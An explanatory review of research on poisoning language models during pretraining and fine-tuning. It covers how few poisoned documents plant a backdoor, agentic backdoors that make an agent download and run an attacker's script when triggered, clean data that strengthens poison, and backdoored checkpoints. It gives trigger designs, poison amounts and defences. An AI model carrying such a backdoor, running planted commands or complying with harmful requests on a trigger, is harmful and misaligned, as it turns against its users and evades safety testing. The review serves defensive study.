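In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan and colleagues used as few as 100 poisoned examples to make T5, a text model from Google, treat a chosen phrase as negative. The poison also affected tasks that were absent from the poisoned examples. This works differently from the transfer of a suffix because the attacker changes what the model associates with a phrase, so any task that uses that association can go wrong. The result doesn't imply that every planted behaviour will spread to other tasks.

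*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) studied whether a backdoor survives later training. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for models with up to seven billion weights. A backdoor that made the models write gibberish survived both instruction tuning and preference training.

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found in *Sleeper Agents* that backdoors planted by fine-tuning survived safety training, and were more likely to do so in larger models. The researchers had full control of the fine-tuning, which an outsider who publishes text on the web would not have.

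Zhang's experiments did not show how the attack scales with the amount of training data. They used the same amount for every model size, whereas developers normally use more for larger models. If an attacker always needed to poison 0.1% of the data, a corpus of ten trillion tokens would require ten billion poisoned tokens, and large models would be protected by the size of their training sets.

### A near-constant number of documents

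Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by fixing the number of poisoned documents instead of their share. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. In the main comparison, each model got about 20 training tokens per weight, a common rule for using computation efficiently. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount.

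Each poisoned document began with a piece of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table shows this amount as a share of the training data for the smallest and largest models.

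| Model size | Training tokens | Poisoned tokens | Share poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 420,000 | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 420,000 | 0.00016% |

The largest model was trained on almost 22 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 poisoned documents were enough for both. At Zhang's poisoning rate of 0.1%, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length for the largest model.

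"Near-constant" is a fair description, though the test was coarse. Souly and colleagues tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, so the minimum needed lies between 100 and 250 for each model size. The experiment could therefore have missed a difference of up to 2.5 times between model sizes, which would still be small compared with the growth in clean data.

The researchers tested a second behaviour, switching from English to German, by resuming the training of a partly trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. When a single batch contained many poisoned examples, the attack needed more of them in total. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model has to be updated on poisoned data a certain number of times, and putting the same number of poisoned examples into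 fewer batches results in fewer of these updates.

### The same test in fine-tuning

For the third, more dangerous behaviour, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse those that did not. Varying the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success, which again depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

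The fine-tuned Llama models still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and usually refused those with a similar phrase. Their scores on general tests were close to those of a model fine-tuned without poison. Ordinary safety and ability tests would therefore probably miss the backdoor.

These experiments tested backdoors that made models produce gibberish, switch languages or comply with harmful requests, and only the first two involved pretraining. Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes the backdoors in the pretraining experiments as simple and low-stakes. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a model can learn to take harmful actions as an agent, or whether more complex behaviour requires more poisoned data.

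The researchers also did not test whether backdoors survive realistic safety training, although a later paper lists their study among those that did. In the language-switching experiment, at least 1,700 further steps of pretraining on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. How quickly it faded depended on how the researchers had mixed the poisoned data into the training set.

The result means that filtering out most of the poisoned training data may not be enough. If an attacker publishes 25,000 such documents and a filter catches 99% of them, 250 remain. However, these particular documents should be easy to catch, since a large part of each is random tokens with very high perplexity.

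### From poisoned text to an agent's commands

A backdoor does more damage if the model can act on a computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent run a command that downloads and executes a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so a single planted command could serve many purposes.

The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch, each on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. In the main experiments, they poisoned 0.1% of the tokens, or about 500,000 documents of 200 tokens each. Later training, which consisted of instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks, used only clean data.

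Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poisoned document. A demonstration is an invented conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. A declaration states in ordinary prose, for example in a technical note, that the trigger calls for the command. The attacker doesn't know which conversation format the developer will use, so the demonstrations were written in 32 public formats, none of which the finished agent used.

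They also compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to place in material the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. A user at that company could type such a path in an ordinary request, so the attacker would not have to do anything more.

The table shows the results for declarations after all the clean training.

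| Trigger | Model size | At least one of 32 replies | Single reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Clean training did not remove the backdoor. On the largest model with the file-path trigger, the rate in the third column averaged only 30% right after pretraining, but was 92.0% after instruction tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model had not yet learned the conversation format, so clean instruction tuning made the backdoor usable.

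Declarations worked far better than demonstrations. On the largest model, demonstrations reached 3.2% with the file path and 0.0% with the rare string. The researchers suggest that a demonstration teaches a pattern of response, which later conversations can overwrite, while a declaration teaches something more like a fact. This explanation fits the results, but they did not examine the models' internals to check it.

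Poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ability tests. They never produced the command in reply to a standard set of command-line requests, and produced it in at most 0.06% of replies to the rare-string requests with the trigger removed. Clean models never produced it.

The file-path trigger may have succeeded much more often partly because of the requests used to test it. These were requests to set up software, sometimes with a remote script, so downloading and running a script was a natural response. For the rare string, the researchers deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything. They report no control in which poisoned models received the setup requests without the company's path, so it is unclear how much of the effect depends on the path itself.

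### What 32 tries do to the headline rate

An attack counts as successful in the headline figure of about 92% if any of 32 replies to a request contains the command. For a single reply, the rate is 50.9%. Hu and colleagues argue that the higher figure is appropriate because a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. Their argument is reasonable for an attacker who targets a whole company, but a person who makes one request with the trigger has a roughly even chance of getting a reply that contains the command.

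Comparing the two rates also shows that the backdoor works much more often on some requests than on others. If every reply to a rare-string request had an independent 1.8% chance of containing the command, 44% of requests would produce it at least once in 32 replies. The measured figure was 10.5%, so the successes must be concentrated in that small group of requests, where about 17% of replies contained the command.

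A success here also means that the command appeared in the model's reply, not that a computer ran it. According to a model judge, 98.5% of the sampled commands for the file-path trigger and 93.7% of those for the rare string would work if executed. Whether they run depends on the software around the model. Hu and colleagues recommend checking commands before they run, asking a person to confirm risky ones, and limiting what the agent can access, none of which requires the developer to know the trigger.

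### Does the danger grow with model size?

In the main experiments, average success rose with model size for both triggers. All three sizes had the same training data and the same poison, so differences in data don't explain the increase. But results varied widely between repeated runs. With the file path trigger, success in the three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24% to 84%, overlapping the smallest model's range but not the largest's.

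Hu and colleagues also trained each model on an amount of data suited to its size, as Souly and colleagues had done. With 50,000 declarations and the rare string, the smallest model produced the command in at least one of 32 replies for 0.6% of requests, the middle one for 20.8% and the largest for 0.8%. These figures do not fit Hu and colleagues' claim that success increased with size in every configuration. Each figure comes from a single run, so the 20.8% may be due to the random seed. The evidence that success rises with model size is weak when larger models also get more data, though it is good when the data stay the same.

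The experiments also show that 250 documents are not always enough to install a backdoor. All five runs with 250 documents failed completely. Two used the rare string, on the two smaller sizes, and three used the file path, one on each size. These documents were about an eighth as long as those used by Souly and colleagues, and the behaviour was harder to learn and had to survive clean training. Any of these differences could explain the failure.

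With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the largest model produced the command at least once for 1.4% of rare-string requests, and in 0.07% of individual replies. The attack was therefore very weak, but still present, at the lowest poisoning rate tested in that series. The 92% and the 0.0005% in the paper's abstract come from different triggers and different amounts of poison, though a reader could easily combine them.

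Hu and colleagues' results suggest that an imperfect data filter could have weakened this attack considerably, although they conclude that a filter would need to catch nearly all the poison. A filter that caught 99% of the 500,000 documents would leave 5,000. On the largest model, both 2,500 and 50,000 documents gave success on about 1% of rare-string requests, compared with 20% for the full amount in the same series. Finding declarations is the harder part, since they look like ordinary technical writing. Searching for suspicious strings may not help either, because Bouaziz and colleagues, whom Hu and colleagues cite, planted a backdoor without the trigger ever appearing in the training data.

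### Clean data that creates a backdoor

In Souly's experiments, extra clean data had little effect on a backdoor. But Clarke and colleagues found that it can produce a strong backdoor where there would otherwise be none. They call this "homeopathic learning", after the false belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

In the main experiment, the researchers told a copy of Qwen3 8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers. Each request to this copy began with the same user's name, and the lists contained no German. A second copy, without the German instruction, continued lists for other users. The researchers then trained a third copy, the student, on these lists and asked it ordinary questions. Earlier work had shown that a student can pick up traits of the model that generated its training data, even when the data is unrelated to those traits. This effect is known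 as subliminal learning.

A student trained on 5,000 lists from the German-speaking teacher never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, the student answered in German 72% of the time if the question contained the chosen name, and never otherwise. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, and using 20 times as many of them produced German answers at most 4% of the time. The extra training steps therefore do not explain the result.

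The researchers found the same pattern in other settings. In one, they trained models on obsolete names of birds, which can lead a model to write as if it lived in the 19th century. In another, they used answers that cheat on a grading test, each paired with an "inoculation prompt", an instruction to show the bad behaviour during training so that the model will not show it elsewhere. They also trained a small image classifier to mislabel digits with a white patch in one corner. The table shows how often each behaviour appeared when the trigger was present.

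| Behaviour | Poisoned examples only | Mixed with clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like a 19th-century person | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Mislabelling new digits | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The effect on misaligned answers matters most for safety, but it is also the smallest. Before any training, the model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time under the same prompt. The researchers also reported each run's highest rate, which somewhat inflates the figures. With a normal prompt, the rate for the mixed data was 4.5%, so a test without the inoculation prompt would have found nothing unusual.

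Poisoning was more effective when the clean data resembled the poisoned data. In the experiment with misaligned answers, replacing the matching clean examples with general instructions lowered the rate from 15.7% to 9.7%, and replacing them with mathematics problems lowered it to 6.0%. In the German experiment, the rate was 0% when the clean data consisted only of general instructions.

### Why contrast matters

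Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression. Suppose the student can attribute the teacher's trait to the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, or to the trigger. Let u be the share it attributes to the task and v the share it attributes to the trigger. A simplified version of training chooses u and v to minimise

n × (1 − u − v)² + (a + q × m) × u² + c × v²

Here n is the number of poisoned examples and m the number of clean ones. The first term is small if the task and the trigger together account for the trait. The constants a and c are penalties for changing the model, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The solution for the trigger's share is

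v = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + q × m))

The researchers assume that a is much smaller than c, because the task takes up most of the prompt and the trigger is only a name. Without clean data, the model therefore links the trait to the task more easily than to the trigger, and the trait does not appear when the model answers an ordinary question, which doesn't involve continuing a list. Clean lists penalize the link to the task because they contain the same task without the trait, so the model has to link the trait more strongly to the trigger.

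With 5,000 poisoned examples and the researchers' illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, the formula gives the following results.

| Clean examples | Trigger's share, same task (q = 1) | Trigger's share, unrelated task (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 76% | 3% |

The formula also predicts that a minimum amount of poison is necessary. With 100 poisoned examples, the trigger's share could never exceed about 6%, however much clean data there was. This agrees with the experiments, in which Qwen3 8B needed about 500 poisoned examples to learn the German backdoor.

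But the formula cannot explain every result. It implies that poisoned data alone should never have much effect, yet the Google model Gemma 3 4B learned the German backdoor from 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, reaching 74% in one run. The effect also depended on the training algorithm, which the formula leaves out. Clarke and colleagues present the formula as a simplified hypothesis.

### When dilution helps

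The new result shows clean data strengthening poison only under certain conditions. With a training set of 30,000 lists, German answers peaked at 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and fell to zero when all or none were. Removing the trigger name from the data eliminated the effect in all nine settings tested. In ordinary subliminal learning, which has no trigger, earlier researchers found that taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher almost eliminated the transfer. Without a feature distinguishing the two sets, clean examples simply contradict the poisoned ones.

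This may also explain why extra clean data had so little effect on Souly's fine-tuned models. For every poisoned request, the training set already included a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. Every run therefore included the contrast between harmful requests with and without the trigger, and the extra clean data added only harmless requests.

Clarke and colleagues used small models, usually trained only a small set of added weights, and constructed the data themselves. They did not test pretraining. An attacker relying on the effect would also need the developer to have enough clean data of the right kind, though the attacker could supply that too.

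The finding is a problem for anyone who audits data one source at a time. An auditor who trained a test model on the 5,000 poisoned lists would have seen no German. The auditor could do better by training on the full mixture and testing the model with features that appear in only one source, such as a name or a template. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing data, but have not tested whether this works.

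Reading the examples would not have helped either, since the lists looked harmless. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* similarly reports that in "phantom transfer", a related attack, the poison was not confined to examples related in meaning to its target, so a filter that removes those examples may leave much of it behind. In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda describe a detection method that identified the planted trait in a test case with both poisoned and clean datasets, but a developer who suspects poisoning may not have a clean version for comparison.

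### Poisoned checkpoints and the supply chain

Instead of training their own model, many developers download and adapt a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of another model's weights. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists checkpoints and training datasets among the parts of an agent that an attacker could compromise before the agent reaches its user. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), another review, cites evidence that backdoors in pretrained models can persist through adaptation and transfer between tasks, so one poisoned checkpoint could affect many products.

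Microsoft published several demonstrations of this route in November 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can cause coding agents to run an attacker's code. The danger resembles the one Hu and colleagues studied, but the attacker acts after pretraining and targets whoever uses the dataset or checkpoint.

An attacker who can alter a checkpoint does not need to poison any data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units of a network, can turn a capable agent into one with a hidden backdoor. The technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining (Pogorelec, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, 2026), so filtering the training data would not stop it. Microsoft also found that leading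 AI agents can detect the edits by looking for unusual weights. That defence may not work against a backdoor learned from data, which need not be confined to a few neurons.

Other tools test the model's behaviour. AI News reports that a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The command that Hu and colleagues planted is also a fixed output, so their models are an obvious next test for such a scanner.

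Switching off an unknown backdoor is harder. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to do this in 16 models by changing their internal activity, using a method other researchers had proposed for detecting backdoors. It worked no better than changing the activity in random directions. A direction calculated from the trigger worked better, but a user would not normally know the trigger. This matters in practice because more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, have names indicating that someone removed their refusal direction. Their weights are expected to differ from the original models', so a difference alone does not reveal a backdoor.

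All these backdoors are demonstrations by researchers. Two recent incidents were also described with the words "poisoned" and "backdoor", but they involved ordinary malicious software, not poisoned training data or behaviour that a model had learned. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026, two releases of a Microsoft software package for building agents contained code that stole login credentials. A month earlier, Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) described a fake code editor extension that gave an attacker lasting access to the user's computer.

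The difference affects which defences are useful. Security software can look for malicious code in a package, but a poisoned checkpoint contains only numbers. A signature can confirm who published a checkpoint and that nobody has changed it since. *Agents of Chaos* points out that such records do not establish that a model behaves safely. An honest publisher may have unknowingly trained it on poisoned data.
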